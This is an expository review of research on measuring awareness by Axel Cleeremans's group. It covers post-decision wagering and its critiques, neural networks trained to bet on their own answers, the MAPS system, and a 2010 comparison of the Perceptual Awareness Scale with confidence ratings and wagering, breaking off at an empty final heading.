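# Metacognitive networks and measures of consciousness: the work of Axel Cleeremans's group

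## How betting came to be used as a test of awareness

Post-decision wagering tests whether a person is aware of the knowledge that guides a response. The person answers a question, such as whether a faint pattern appeared on a screen, and then bets a high or a low amount on having been right. Three researchers at Oxford proposed it as a measure of awareness in 2007, and Axel Cleeremans's group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles soon took it up. In 2010 the group published neural networks that learn to bet on their own answers and, with colleagues in Denmark, an experiment that compared betting with two other ways of reporting awareness. Both arose from the problem of how to measure awareness, which is much older than wagering.

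### Correct answers from people who say they are guessing

In 1885 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow, serving as their own subjects, felt two slightly different pressures on a finger, judged which was stronger and rated their preference from 0 to 3. When they gave a 0, meaning no preference, they still chose correctly well over half the time. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) also describes an 1898 experiment in which Boris Sidis showed people cards from so far away that they reported only a blurred spot. They still guessed better than chance whether a card carried a letter or a digit.

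Accuracy on such a task is an objective measure, because the experimenter can score it without asking what the person experienced. The person's own statement ("only a blur") is a subjective measure. If accuracy is the test of awareness, then Sidis's subjects were aware of the letters, and no experiment could reveal unconscious perception, because the definition excludes it. Using the statement as the test means trusting it, and around 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen gave a reason not to. People differ in how much evidence they need before they will say that they saw something, a threshold called the response criterion. If two people have the same dim glimpse of a square, the bolder one may report a square while the more cautious one reports nothing and so looks unaware.

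Timmermans and Cleeremans write in *How can we measure awareness?* that an ideal measure would be both exhaustive and exclusive. An exhaustive measure detects all the conscious knowledge a person has. A report is not exhaustive if a cautious observer says "nothing" despite being conscious of something. An exclusive measure never counts unconscious knowledge as conscious. A report is not exclusive if someone who saw only a flicker says "square" because unconscious processing of the shape influenced the answer. Accuracy in a forced choice may well be exhaustive, but it is not exclusive because it cannot separate conscious from unconscious knowledge. Timmermans and Cleeremans suspect that no measure can be both.

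Experimenters therefore tend to combine accuracy with reports, most often confidence ratings, in which people say how sure they are that their answer was correct. *Measuring consciousness*, a 2008 review by Seth, Dienes, Cleeremans and colleagues, sets out two rules for interpreting the combination. Under the guessing criterion, above-chance accuracy on trials a person calls guesses indicates unconscious knowledge. An example would be 60 correct answers in 100 "guesses" when chance would give 50. Under the zero-correlation criterion, knowledge is unconscious if reports of awareness are unrelated to accuracy. A person who is right 70% of the time both when "sure" and when "guessing" has knowledge but cannot tell when they are using it. Caution distorts results more under the guessing criterion, because someone who says "guess" whenever in doubt will produce accurate guesses without any unconscious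 knowledge. The zero-correlation criterion can allow for a steady bias, but not for one that drifts from trial to trial.

Type-2 sensitivity measures how well a person's ratings or bets separate their correct answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how often they bet high overall. The usual calculation converts the proportion of high bets after correct answers and the proportion after wrong answers to z-scores (positions on a normal curve), then subtracts the second from the first. If one person bets high after 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a more timid person does so after 50% and 16%, both score about 1.0. A person who bets high equally often after correct and wrong answers scores zero.

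Whether any of this bears on consciousness depends on one's theory of consciousness. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when one is aware of being in it. A perception can guide a guess without this awareness, in which case it is unconscious. It becomes conscious through a higher-order thought, which is a thought about the perception and need not itself be conscious. On this view, finding out whether people know that they know something comes close to finding out whether their knowledge is conscious. Other philosophers, including Ned Block, think that an experience can occur without any thought about it, so a person who does not know they saw something may still have seen it.

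### The experiments of 2007

Researchers had already used betting when they could not rely on verbal reports. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, describe how Ted Ruffman and colleagues asked three-year-olds to bet tokens on where a story character would go, because children that young may not understand what "confident" means. Others had trained rhesus monkeys to bet tokens on their own perceptual and memory judgements. In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey went further and proposed that wagering was a better measure of awareness than verbal report in adults too. They tested it with three tasks that people were thought to do well without knowing why.

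GY, a man whose visual cortex was damaged in a car accident, has blindsight, meaning he can detect or locate things in a part of his visual field where he says he sees nothing. On each trial he judged whether a faint grating was present there and then placed a small or a large bet. He was right about 70% of the time, far more often than chance, but bet high on only about half of his correct answers. According to Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff in *Betting on Consciousness*, he bet high as anyone would when he consciously saw the stimulus.

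In artificial grammar learning, healthy volunteers memorised strings of letters and were then told that the strings obeyed a complicated set of rules. They sorted new strings by whether they obeyed the rules, and bet on each decision. They sorted well but often bet low on correct decisions. High bets were still more common after correct decisions than after errors (45% against 32%), so by the zero-correlation criterion some of the knowledge was conscious. The bets also don't show what kind of knowledge the volunteers lacked, because a bet tests only certainty about the decision, not awareness of the rule. A native speaker, for example, can be certain that a sentence is grammatical without knowing which rule makes it so.

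In the Iowa gambling task, players drew cards from four decks, two that made money over time and two that lost it. They bet on each card before turning it over. Most came to favour the good decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from them before they began to bet aggressively. In a second version, the experimenters stopped every ten trials to ask players what they knew about the game, and the delay disappeared. Earlier studies of this task had disagreed about whether players knew what they were doing. In *Post-decision wagering*, Persaud (2009) takes this result as a sign that the questions had changed what the players knew.

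That result helps to explain why the three called wagering objective. A bet requires no introspective report, so it should disturb the person's state of mind less than a question does. It also avoids words such as "aware" and "confident", which people interpret differently, and gives people a reason to reveal what they know. People who only rate their confidence "may underrate their confidence or withhold conscious knowledge", according to the paper's opening (reproduced in Bownds, 2007), because they gain nothing by being candid. Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is* reports a further argument. GY's choice between a high and a low bet was much like his choice between "yes" and "no", yet he made only the yes-or-no choice well, which suggested to the researchers that successful betting requires awareness of one's performance.

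### What a bet measures

Anil Seth replied within the year in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, which appeared in print in 2008. People have to judge an answer to bet sensibly on it, so a bet is evidence about what they know of their own knowledge (metacognition) and only indirectly about what they see. Seth added that no behaviour of any kind could measure experience directly. Persaud and colleagues answered, in the title of their own note, that experiments show what wagering measures. This does not meet the objection, because an experiment can show that bets and reports agree without showing that either captures the experience itself. Seth and colleagues concluded that a bet is no more objective than a confidence rating and that it too has a response criterion, because people must decide how much evidence justifies the larger stake. The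 dependence on metacognition is not a problem for someone who accepts Rosenthal's theory, in which awareness of one's own state makes the state conscious, but for anyone else, GY's low bets are compatible with some faint experience on his blind side.

The statistical results are also compatible with some awareness. Persaud and colleagues used a Pearson chi-square test to check whether bets and accuracy were independent. Remigiusz Szczepanowski argued in *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) that this test cannot handle partial independence, where the two are linked in one part of the data but not in another. The alternative compares how well two models fit the counts, one that assumes no association between accuracy and low bets and one that allows every association. Szczepanowski, Wierzchoń and Szulżycki (2017), in *Neuronal Network and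 Awareness Measures of Post-Decision Wagering Behavior*, report that the 2010 analysis found conscious knowledge in some people whose betting had seemed to show none. They recommend examining low bets most closely, because awareness is most likely to be missed there.

Colin Clifford and colleagues (2008) questioned whether GY's lost earnings showed a lack of awareness. The bets paid even odds, so a correct answer won the stake and a wrong one lost it. Anyone who expects to be right more than half the time therefore earns most by betting high on every trial, including those that turn out wrong. A fully rational and aware bettor would show no relation between bets and accuracy, and would count as unaware under the zero-correlation criterion. Clifford and colleagues also reproduced GY's results with a model in which a single piece of sensory evidence determines both the yes-or-no answer and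 the bet. Persaud replies that wagering does not depend on separate evidence for the two decisions, and that if GY used the same evidence profitably in one and unprofitably in the other, this is hard to explain without a lack of awareness. But the difference could also arise if GY demanded more evidence before risking the larger sum, which people often have a reason to do.

### Loss aversion

Most people feel the loss of £10 more keenly than a gain of £10. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher (2008) pointed out that this loss aversion would explain why people bet low when they think they are guessing. Expected earnings cannot explain this, because a pure guess at even odds earns nothing on average, whatever the stake. Loss aversion would equally explain low bets by people who know they are probably right.

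A made-up case, offered purely as an illustration, shows the size of the problem. Let p be a person's chance of being right, and suppose that losses weigh L times as heavily as gains. Each pound staked at even odds is then worth p − L(1 − p) to that person, so a high bet is the better choice only if

p / (1 − p) > L.

At 70% accuracy the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Each pound staked is worth 10p to a person with L = 2, who should bet high, and minus 20p to a person with L = 3, who should bet low. Although both know equally well that they are correct seven times in ten, an experimenter who reads low bets as a lack of awareness would call only the first person aware.

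Persaud recommends controls within one person, such as GY's high bets on stimuli he consciously saw. GY's dislike of losing was presumably the same throughout, but such controls answer this objection only if accuracy is equal in the two conditions. Someone with L = 3 will bet high whenever accuracy is above 75%, which it easily is for clearly visible stimuli.

In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested the effect of loss aversion by changing the stakes. Thirteen people, in two sessions of 1,440 trials each, judged whether a briefly flashed and masked string of letters was a word. The string stayed on screen for 100%, 80% or 50% of the time each person needed to reach 79% accuracy. The low bet was 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. As the high stake rose, people bet high on fewer of their correct answers,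 even when the words were easiest to see. Their ability to tell words from non-words did not change. A measure of awareness should not vary with the amount at stake when perception stays the same.

In the illustration above, the size of the stake makes no difference because it multiplies gains and losses alike. In the model that Fleming and Dolan fitted to the bets, each further pound matters less than the one before, and this decline is faster for gains than for losses, so larger stakes require more certainty. The weight on losses in the fitted model ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across participants, with a mean of 2.74. These values are not strictly comparable with L, but they fall on both sides of 2.33, so differences as large as those in the illustration do occur among ordinary volunteers.

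Most of the change was in the response criterion, but type-2 sensitivity for the hardest words also fell, from 0.91 with a £1 high bet to 0.50 with a £10 one. The model predicted no such fall, and Fleming and Dolan leave its cause open. They also observe that changing the stakes alone could have raised or lowered GY's proportion of high bets, and so changed the conclusion about his awareness.

### Wagers, ratings and bets without losses

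The distortion might have been worth accepting if bets had been much more sensitive than ratings. Dienes and Seth compared the two in artificial grammar learning with 70 students. Forty of them bet one or two sweets on each decision, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The groups learned about equally well (65% and 67% correct). Accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, and 15.2 points higher when students said they were sure to some degree than when they said they were guessing. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but the data rule out an advantage for betting of more than 2 points. Bettors were also more cautious, choosing the low option 63% of the time, compared with 46% for raters.

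To measure aversion to risk, the experimenters asked most of the students what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance at a prize. The more risk-averse the bettors were, the less conscious knowledge their bets seemed to reveal (a correlation of 0.52 between willingness to take risks and type-2 sensitivity). The ratings showed no reliable link with risk aversion, though only 20 raters took the risk test. The students bet sweets rather than money, but bets of one or two pounds in the grammar task of Persaud and colleagues had separated accurate from inaccurate decisions no better.

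A second experiment, with 30 students, removed the possibility of losing. After each decision, the student shuffled two cards, one marked with a sweet and one without, and picked one face down. The student then chose whether the reward would depend on the grammar decision or on the card. Schurger and Sher had suggested a similar design. It also gives "guess" a definite meaning, because a person who prefers the card is treating the decision as no better than a coin toss. Students chose the card 28% of the time, and on those trials their grammar decisions were still 58% correct, against 75% when they chose to rely on the decision. The guessing criterion still indicated unconscious knowledge after the experimenters had removed the main reasons for excessive caution.

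Dienes and Seth add that risk aversion did not affect this measure, and put the upper limit of the correlation at 0.11. A sample of thirty people is too small to support so tight a limit; the standard calculation gives a range of about −0.3 to 0.4. The design is a better argument against an effect of risk aversion, because people have nothing to lose by betting. In *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, Mealor and Dienes (2012) had people give the grammar decision and the bet in a single keypress, so that a fleeting feeling of confidence could not fade between the two. Accuracy was 60% when people chose the random gamble and 73% when they bet on their own decision.

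Seth and colleagues also worried that a person might learn to bet well without awareness, placing high bets on the right answers while believing they were all guesses. Removing losses does not address this worry. Dienes and Seth accept that animals, and perhaps people, could learn to bet this way. They regard the matter as settled for machines, citing a 2007 paper in which Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali trained simple neural networks to bet high on correct answers and low on wrong ones.

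## Neural networks that learn to bet on their own answers

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Maria" and "wife", the network had to produce the relative, in this case her husband Roberto. Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. But after training, some of the hidden units (those between input and output) responded to nationality. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, use this network to state their problem. Its answers depended on nationality, but it could use that information only to produce them. They call this knowledge "in the network" rather than "for the network", a phrase they take from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith.

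Their remedy was a second network that takes the internal states of the first as its input. If the second network learns to use those states, the first network's knowledge becomes available for another purpose. The pair then has a simple form of metarepresentation, which means representing one's own internal state rather than the world. According to higher-order thought theory, awareness depends on representations of this kind. Betting was a natural task for the second network because a good bet depends on the state of the bettor's own knowledge.

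In the 2007 version, the first-order network learned to identify digits from the seven segments of a watch display. The second-order network received the activity of the first-order network's 100 hidden units and learned to bet on each identification. Its bets were good at first, fell to chance after about 40 passes through the digits, and then improved again. At first nearly every identification was wrong, so betting low on everything worked. By the 40th pass half were right, so betting the same way every time no longer worked. Later the second-order network mostly bet high. A bettor that followed only the overall success rate would produce the same curve, so the later improvement is weak evidence that the network could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

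### The architecture

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built networks for the three tasks that Persaud and colleagues had given to people. For blindsight and artificial grammar, the first-order network is an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input. Activity passes from the input units through a hidden layer to an output layer with one unit for each input unit, and training adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between output and input. A winner-take-all rule then picks the most active output unit as the answer or, in the grammar task, the most active letter at each position in the string. The answer is correct if the network accepts a stimulus that is present or a string that is grammatical, or rejects an absent stimulus or an ungrammatical string.

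The second-order network begins with a comparator, a layer that computes the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit. Suppose four input units have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the network outputs 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The comparator then holds the whole pattern of differences, 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, whereas training squares the differences and adds them, which gives 0.02 regardless of which units the two errors fall on.

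The comparator's units feed two betting units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Each betting unit computes a weighted sum of the differences, and the more active of the two determines the bet. The comparator's connections are fixed, and training changes only the weights leading to the betting units. Feedback rewards high bets on correct answers and low bets on wrong ones.

The blindsight networks learned to bet while they were learning to recognise stimuli. People, however, can bet on their performance in a new task without relearning how to bet, and the researchers wanted the grammar networks to do the same. They therefore pre-trained these networks on random patterns, letting the first-order network learn only half of them. The second-order network learned to bet high when output matched input and low when it did not. The researchers then reset the first-order network to its starting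 state and froze the betting weights before training on the grammar, so any later change in the bets had to come from the first-order network.

### Three ways to produce low awareness

Each simulation used 15 networks per set. To imitate blindsight, the researchers tested trained networks on familiar patterns and again on the same patterns with added noise. They added noise instead of cutting the connections between the two networks because cutting them would have separated betting from performance by design, and because noise in the input more closely resembles damage to the visual cortex, the usual cause of blindsight.

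In the grammar simulation, the researchers could not tell the networks the rules, as Persaud and colleagues had told their volunteers. Instead, they simulated low awareness by training one set of networks for three blocks, and high awareness by training the other set for twelve.

| Condition | High bet, correct | High bet, wrong | Low bet, correct | Low bet, wrong | Advantageous bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
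| GY, faint stimuli | 12 | 6 | 62 | 20 | 32 |
| Networks, added noise | 29 | 2 | 49.5 | 19.5 | 48.5 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 72 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 80 |
| Networks, no added noise | 50.5 | 4.5 | 29.5 | 15.5 | 66 |
| Volunteers, rules unknown | 36 | 6.5 | 44.5 | 13 | 49 |
| Networks, short training | 36.5 | 8.5 | 35.5 | 19.5 | 56 |
| Volunteers, rules known | 53.2 | 7.3 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 72.6 |
| Networks, long training | 63.5 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 65 |

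All figures are percentages of trials. A bet is advantageous if it is high on a correct answer or low on a wrong one. Pasquali and colleagues used a published graph to estimate the figures for volunteers who knew the rules. GY's figures come from trials on which he located a stimulus. He bet high on 16% of his correct answers in those trials, and on about half when he judged whether a grating was present.

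The researchers describe the fit as good. The networks located noisy stimuli almost as accurately as clear ones (78.5% and 80%), while their rate of advantageous bets fell to chance. But the networks bet poorly even without added noise. Betting high on every trial would have made 80% of their bets advantageous, compared with the 66% they achieved. After long training on the grammar, the same strategy would have achieved 98%, compared with their 65%.

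The Iowa gambling task needed a different design, because a comparator works only when the right answer is already in the input, and a player choosing a deck cannot know the outcome until the card is turned. The first-order network therefore learned from wins and losses. Its hidden units fed directly into the hidden layer of a second-order network, which learned to bet high on winning cards. To model low awareness, the researchers gave the second-order network a low learning rate. Its bets then lagged behind the first-order network's deck choices, as people's bets lag behind their own choices. With a high learning rate, the lag nearly disappeared. This result was almost guaranteed, since a network that learns slowly will fall behind one that learns fast.

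Pasquali and colleagues think the knowledge in this third simulation need not be conscious. The second-order network builds on the same hidden activity that produces the choice, and it learns from the same outcomes. In their view, it re-represents the content of the first-order knowledge but not its accuracy, so nothing in the system distinguishes "I know this" from "I am guessing". They add that human players also see after every card whether their bet was right, and could learn to bet well without awareness. Seth and colleagues had raised the same worry about wagering in general. The group had taken a different view of the 2007 network, which read hidden units in the same way but which they called wholly independent of the first-order network's causal chain.

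### Sensitivity and caution

The share of advantageous bets depends partly on how often a bettor bets high, whereas type-2 sensitivity does not. The 2010 paper does not report type-2 sensitivity, so the values here are rough estimates newly calculated from the pooled percentages in the table. With faint stimuli, the networks bet high on 37% of correct answers (29 out of 78.5) and 9% of wrong ones (2 out of 21.5). GY bet high on 16% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones. Type-2 sensitivity, the difference between the z-scores of these two rates, is about 1.0 for the networks and −0.25 for GY. With clear stimuli, it is about 1.1 for the networks and 1.7 for GY.

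Noise therefore made the networks more cautious but hardly affected their ability to tell when they were right. One measure of caution, the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed, rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in the networks and from 0 to 0.9 in GY. The networks reproduce GY's caution but not his loss of sensitivity, which was the better evidence that he was unaware of what he saw. The networks probably became more cautious because an autoassociator cannot reproduce random noise, so even when it answers correctly, it makes the larger reproduction errors that it learned to bet low on.

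Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, ran their own signal-detection analysis and found the same pattern of preserved sensitivity and a very conservative criterion. They acknowledge that this pattern diverges from GY's data. They suggest the data may be at fault, because Morten Overgaard and colleagues found that graded scales, unlike a choice of two bets, show preserved sensitivity in blindsight too. But the networks also had only two bets, and their sensitivity was still visible, so a two-option scale cannot be the whole explanation unless it affects people differently from networks.

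The match is closer for the grammar task. Type-2 sensitivity rises from about 0.3 to 1.2 in the volunteers and from 0.5 to 1.05 in the networks, although the 1.05 depends on the 2% of trials that the long-trained networks got wrong. Another weakness of the comparison is that the networks' accuracy rose from 72% to 98%, whereas Persaud and colleagues compared two levels of awareness at roughly similar accuracy, showing informed volunteers each string for less time to hold their accuracy down. When Timmermans and colleagues repeated the simulation and tested the networks after every block, betting improved along with accuracy, even though the betting weights were frozen. The simulation shows how better knowledge can lead to better bets, but not how awareness could change while knowledge stays the same.

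### A separate signal for confidence

In most signal-detection accounts, the answer and the confidence come from the same evidence. The evidence lies on a single scale with a boundary in the middle, and the side it falls on determines the answer. A further boundary on each side separates guesses near the middle from confident answers further out, so confidence depends on the strength of the signal. Clifford and colleagues reproduced GY's results with a model of this general kind. According to Pasquali and colleagues, the bet in the comparator networks depends instead on a separate signal, the pattern of first-order errors, which reflects how well the output matches the input.

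The two accounts make different predictions about people who sort strings at chance. If answer and confidence share one signal, these people have nothing on which to base their confidence. Scott, Dienes and Seth reported at a 2011 conference that people at chance in a grammar task could still judge, better than chance, which of their decisions were right. Timmermans and colleagues argue that a comparator could make this possible, since a pattern of errors may contain information that their total does not. But they also cite modelling by Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau that favoured a hierarchical model over separate channels. In a hierarchical model, confidence depends on further processing of the first signal. The grammar networks of Timmermans and colleagues behaved much as such a model would predict, and their sensitivity in betting followed their accuracy.

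So the networks show how a separate signal could work, but choosing between the accounts requires human data. A better-supported advantage is that the networks learn where to draw the line between high and low bets, whereas signal-detection models usually take the boundaries as given. The networks still depend on a response criterion, however, because a betting unit has to treat some errors as small enough for a high bet. This criterion shifted when the researchers added noise.

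### Learning to be conscious

The networks illustrate Cleeremans's radical plasticity thesis, which holds that consciousness is something the brain learns to do by redescribing its own activity to itself. In the group's example, the supplementary motor area becomes active before the primary motor cortex whenever a person acts. The first region influences the second through the connection between them, but nothing in the brain represents this influence. If the brain learns to predict the second region's activity from the first's, it acquires such a representation, and Cleeremans and colleagues propose that people experience it as an intention to act. Both the learning and the metarepresentations it produces are unconscious.

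One objection is that metarepresentations are still representations. If an ordinary representation is not conscious in itself, it is unclear why a second one about it should produce consciousness. The 2007 paper answers that metarepresentations inform an agent about its own states and so let it come to understand how it works. This explains what metarepresentations are useful for, but someone who agrees with Ned Block that experience can occur without any thought about it can still ask why that use should involve experience.

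The thesis was originally that conscious experience occurs if and only if a system has learned about its own representations of the world. Cleeremans (2011) added that these representations must have acquired value for the system, a condition that the 2007 paper had mentioned only in passing. He argues that a thermostat that announced the temperature and its own decisions would not be conscious, because the announcements would be just one more process attached to the switch. It would come somewhat closer to being conscious if it learned to care about some temperatures more than others. He also required the first-order representation to be strong, stable and distinct from its competitors. Weak representations can still influence behaviour, as when a word flashed too briefly to see speeds up a response. Very strong ones, such as those a skilled reader uses to process small words, can work without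 awareness because they no longer need supervision.

According to the 2011 paper, the brain learns by trying to predict how its actions will affect the world and other people, and how activity in one of its regions will affect another. A year later, Timmermans and colleagues described these three kinds of prediction as loops. They argued that the brain's learning about itself depends on the loop that involves other people, because people come to understand themselves by building models of others. As evidence, they pointed to brain areas that are active both in social tasks and in judging one's own performance. This overlap is compatible with a shared mechanism but does not show that one ability depends on the other.

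In *Learning to be conscious* (2020), Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues renamed the theory the Self-Organizing Metarepresentational Account. They try to reconcile higher-order theories with global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when it is available throughout the brain. They suggest that repeated redescription could build the workspace. They concede that there is little evidence that the brain learns about itself, and they leave open whether the second-order system must be causally independent of the first. In 2010, that independence had been a core assumption and the reason for denying that the Iowa network's knowledge had to be conscious.

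None of this makes the networks conscious. Pasquali and colleagues say the networks obviously aren't, despite labeling two of their conditions "High Consciousness" and "Low Consciousness". The networks lack most of what matters for consciousness in the group's own theory. Nothing has value for them, and they have no other agents to learn from. Timmermans and colleagues add that the networks compute each answer in a single step, and that the second-order network cannot influence the first-order network while it is working.

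### MAPS

*MAPS* (2025), by Juan David Vargas, Pasquali, Cleeremans and colleagues, partly addresses the first of these limits. It combines the comparator and betting units with a cascade, in which activation builds up gradually over 50 steps. The researchers asked whether a second-order network would also improve performance on the main task, which the 2010 simulations had not tested. They ran each version of the blindsight and grammar networks 450 times from different random starting points. The table gives accuracy on the main task, followed by the accuracy of the bets.

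| Task | Neither addition | Cascade only | Second-order network only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Grammar, short training | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.61 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.82 |
| Grammar, long training | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.58 |

In the blindsight task, the second-order network raised betting accuracy from chance to 0.86, but without the cascade it did not significantly improve how well the system located the stimulus. The cascade alone located the stimulus as well as the full system did. In the grammar task, the second-order network alone helped only after short training, and again less than the cascade did.

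The high betting scores for grammar are hard to interpret. After short training, the version with neither addition made the right bet only 14% of the time. Reversing all its bets would give 86%, slightly more than the full system achieved. After long training, the same reversal would give 62%, again slightly more than the full system. The second-order network may have learned little beyond which bet was usually right. The paper does not report type-2 sensitivity, which would show whether the network had learned more than that.

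The researchers then put the second-order network into reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The correct bet was high whenever the latest reward exceeded a running average of recent ones, so the agents were betting on whether they were doing better than usual. In five simplified Atari games, with three runs per version, the full system scored significantly higher than the baseline in three: Seaquest (1.65 against 0.48), Asterix (1.38 against 0.71) and Space Invaders (24.4 against 20.2). The difference was not significant in Breakout or Freeway. The second-order network alone helped only in Asterix, where it outscored the full system. In Space Invaders, the cascade alone scored highest.

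A shorter paper on the system, included in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), reports results from longer training on two of the games. The full system scored 6.15 in Seaquest, against 1.21 for the baseline, and 5.77 in Asterix, against 2.49. In Seaquest, neither addition helped by itself when the cascade was confined to the first-order network, which is the clearest sign that the two can help in combination. However, each version was run only three times, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

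The researchers left the cascade out of games with several agents because it needed too much computing time. The second-order network slightly raised average rewards in two games about harvesting apples and made no difference in one about chemical reactions. In a fourth game, where agents compete to claim territory, rewards rose from 63.5 to 76.5, and the advantage held over ten runs. The strongest agent from earlier work still earned more in three of the four games, and *MAPS* presents these results as preliminary.

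## The 2010 comparison of three ways of reporting awareness

The networks could report only by betting, but people can also describe what they saw. The group tested whether such descriptions reveal more than bets do. *Measuring consciousness: Is one measure better than the other?* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) compared wagering with confidence ratings and with the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), on which people rate how clearly they saw a stimulus. Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans worked in Brussels, and their co-authors Kristian Sandberg and Morten Overgaard worked in Denmark.

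### How participants built the scale

Overgaard and Thomas Ramsøy published the PAS in 2004. No experimenter can compare a report of an experience with the experience itself, so Overgaard and Ramsøy asked participants to work out how many degrees of clarity they could tell apart. Five people watched geometric figures appear for 16 to 192 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, a second image that interferes with perception of the first. The participants identified each figure's shape, colour and position, and used a scale they had created themselves to rate how clearly they had seen each feature.

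They could choose anything from two points to a hundred, according to Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*. Some began with six but could not say where one point ended and the next began. All five finished with four points, which they labelled differently but defined in the same way:

1. No experience: not even a faint feeling that something appeared.
2. Brief glimpse: a feeling that something was there, with no idea what it was.
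3. Almost clear experience: a blurry view, with some idea of what it was.
4. Clear experience: a view of the whole stimulus without difficulty.

People new to the scale tend to confuse the first two points. If they have no idea what they saw, they often report no experience, even when they felt something was there. Overgaard and Sandberg therefore recommend at least 40 practice trials, during which the experimenter stops people to ask why they chose a rating. In their pilot work, people who were given the labels without a thorough explanation seemed to show more unconscious perception. Participants in the 2010 comparison had 48 practice trials but read all their instructions on a screen.

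The scale had already changed one conclusion about blindsight. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who reported seeing nothing in the upper right of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. She first identified figures shown there and said only whether she had seen each one. She denied seeing 26 of the 33 figures but identified 12 of those 26 correctly (46%, where chance was 33%). Her yes-or-no answers were not significantly related to her accuracy. When she used the PAS instead, her accuracy rose with her ratings, and the researchers concluded that her vision there was conscious but severely degraded. However, she had correctly identified six of the seven figures she said she saw, so her yes-or-no answers may also have been related to her accuracy, with too few trials for the relation to reach significance.

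### The experiment

Thirty-six healthy people, half in Brussels and half in Aarhus, took part in the 2010 comparison. On each of 336 trials, a circle, square, diamond or triangle appeared for one of 12 durations, from 16 to 192 ms in steps of 16. A mask made up of all four shapes followed. The participant pressed a key to identify the shape, then gave a rating on a four-point scale. Each participant used one of the three scales throughout, with 12 people randomly assigned to each scale.

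| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | No experience | A vague experience | An almost clear experience | A clear experience |
| Confidence | Not confident at all | Slightly confident | Quite confident | Very confident |
| Wagering | €5 | €10 | €15 | €20 |

Participants wagered imaginary money. Sandberg and colleagues looked for the scale whose ratings best predicted accuracy and whose lowest rating went with accuracy closest to chance. If all three scales are equally exclusive, that scale would be the most exhaustive, meaning that it would miss the smallest amount of conscious knowledge.

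| Result | PAS | Confidence | Wagering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the odds of a correct answer, per step up the scale | 6.29 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
| Accuracy at the lowest rating (chance is 25%) | 27.9% | 36.6% | 42.0% |
| Duration at which that accuracy first rose above chance | 80 ms | 64 ms | 48 ms |

The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If someone is right half the time at one rating, the odds are 1. One step up the PAS raises the odds to 6.29, or 86% correct. One step up raises accuracy to about 79% on the confidence scale and 80% on the wagering scale.

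These multipliers are for the average stimulus duration, about 104 ms. At 64 ms, the fitted model gives multipliers of roughly 5.4 for the PAS, 1.9 for confidence and 2.3 for wagering, so the PAS had a larger advantage when the shapes were hard to see. At about 140 ms, the multiplier for confidence equals that for the PAS, but this matters little because people were almost always right at that duration unless they gave the lowest rating.

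By the guessing criterion, all three scales indicated some unconscious knowledge, but the PAS indicated very little. The researchers concluded that the PAS was the most exhaustive of the three and that wagering performed worst. Participants who wagered revealed the least of what they knew in this experiment, although Persaud and colleagues had expected the chance of winning money to make people reveal more.

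Sandberg and colleagues' explanation is that people do what the instructions ask. People asked to report confidence wait until they are fairly sure of the answer, whereas people asked to report clarity can distinguish a vague impression from nothing before they are sure of anything. People asked to bet treat the task as gambling, so their strategy and attitude to risk affect the result.

### Is awareness graded?

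People also spread their answers differently over the scales. With confidence ratings and bets, they used the two extremes more than the middle points at every duration, and bettors rarely wagered €10 or €15. With the PAS, "a vague experience" was the most common rating at 80 ms and "an almost clear experience" at 96 ms.

On the PAS, accuracy also differed between the middle ratings. From 32 ms onwards, participants were more accurate when they gave a rating of 2 than when they gave a 1, and from 64 ms they were more accurate still when they gave a 3 or 4. Bettors, by contrast, were as accurate when they staked €10 as when they staked either of the two larger amounts, at every duration. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that awareness of a stimulus comes in degrees, at least in this task, whereas others had argued that a stimulus is either conscious or not.

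The bets are poor evidence on this question. If they paid even odds, as in the original wagering experiments, someone trying to win as much as possible would bet either the most or the least, however finely graded the experience. The accuracy of the middle PAS ratings is better evidence, because it shows that people were not choosing those points at random. But it doesn't settle the question, because a person who sees one corner of a square perfectly and the rest not at all might also call the experience vague. Accuracy did not differ between ratings of 3 and 4 on any scale, so either the task needed only three points or experience can become clearer after a person has seen enough to answer.

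### Weaknesses of the comparison

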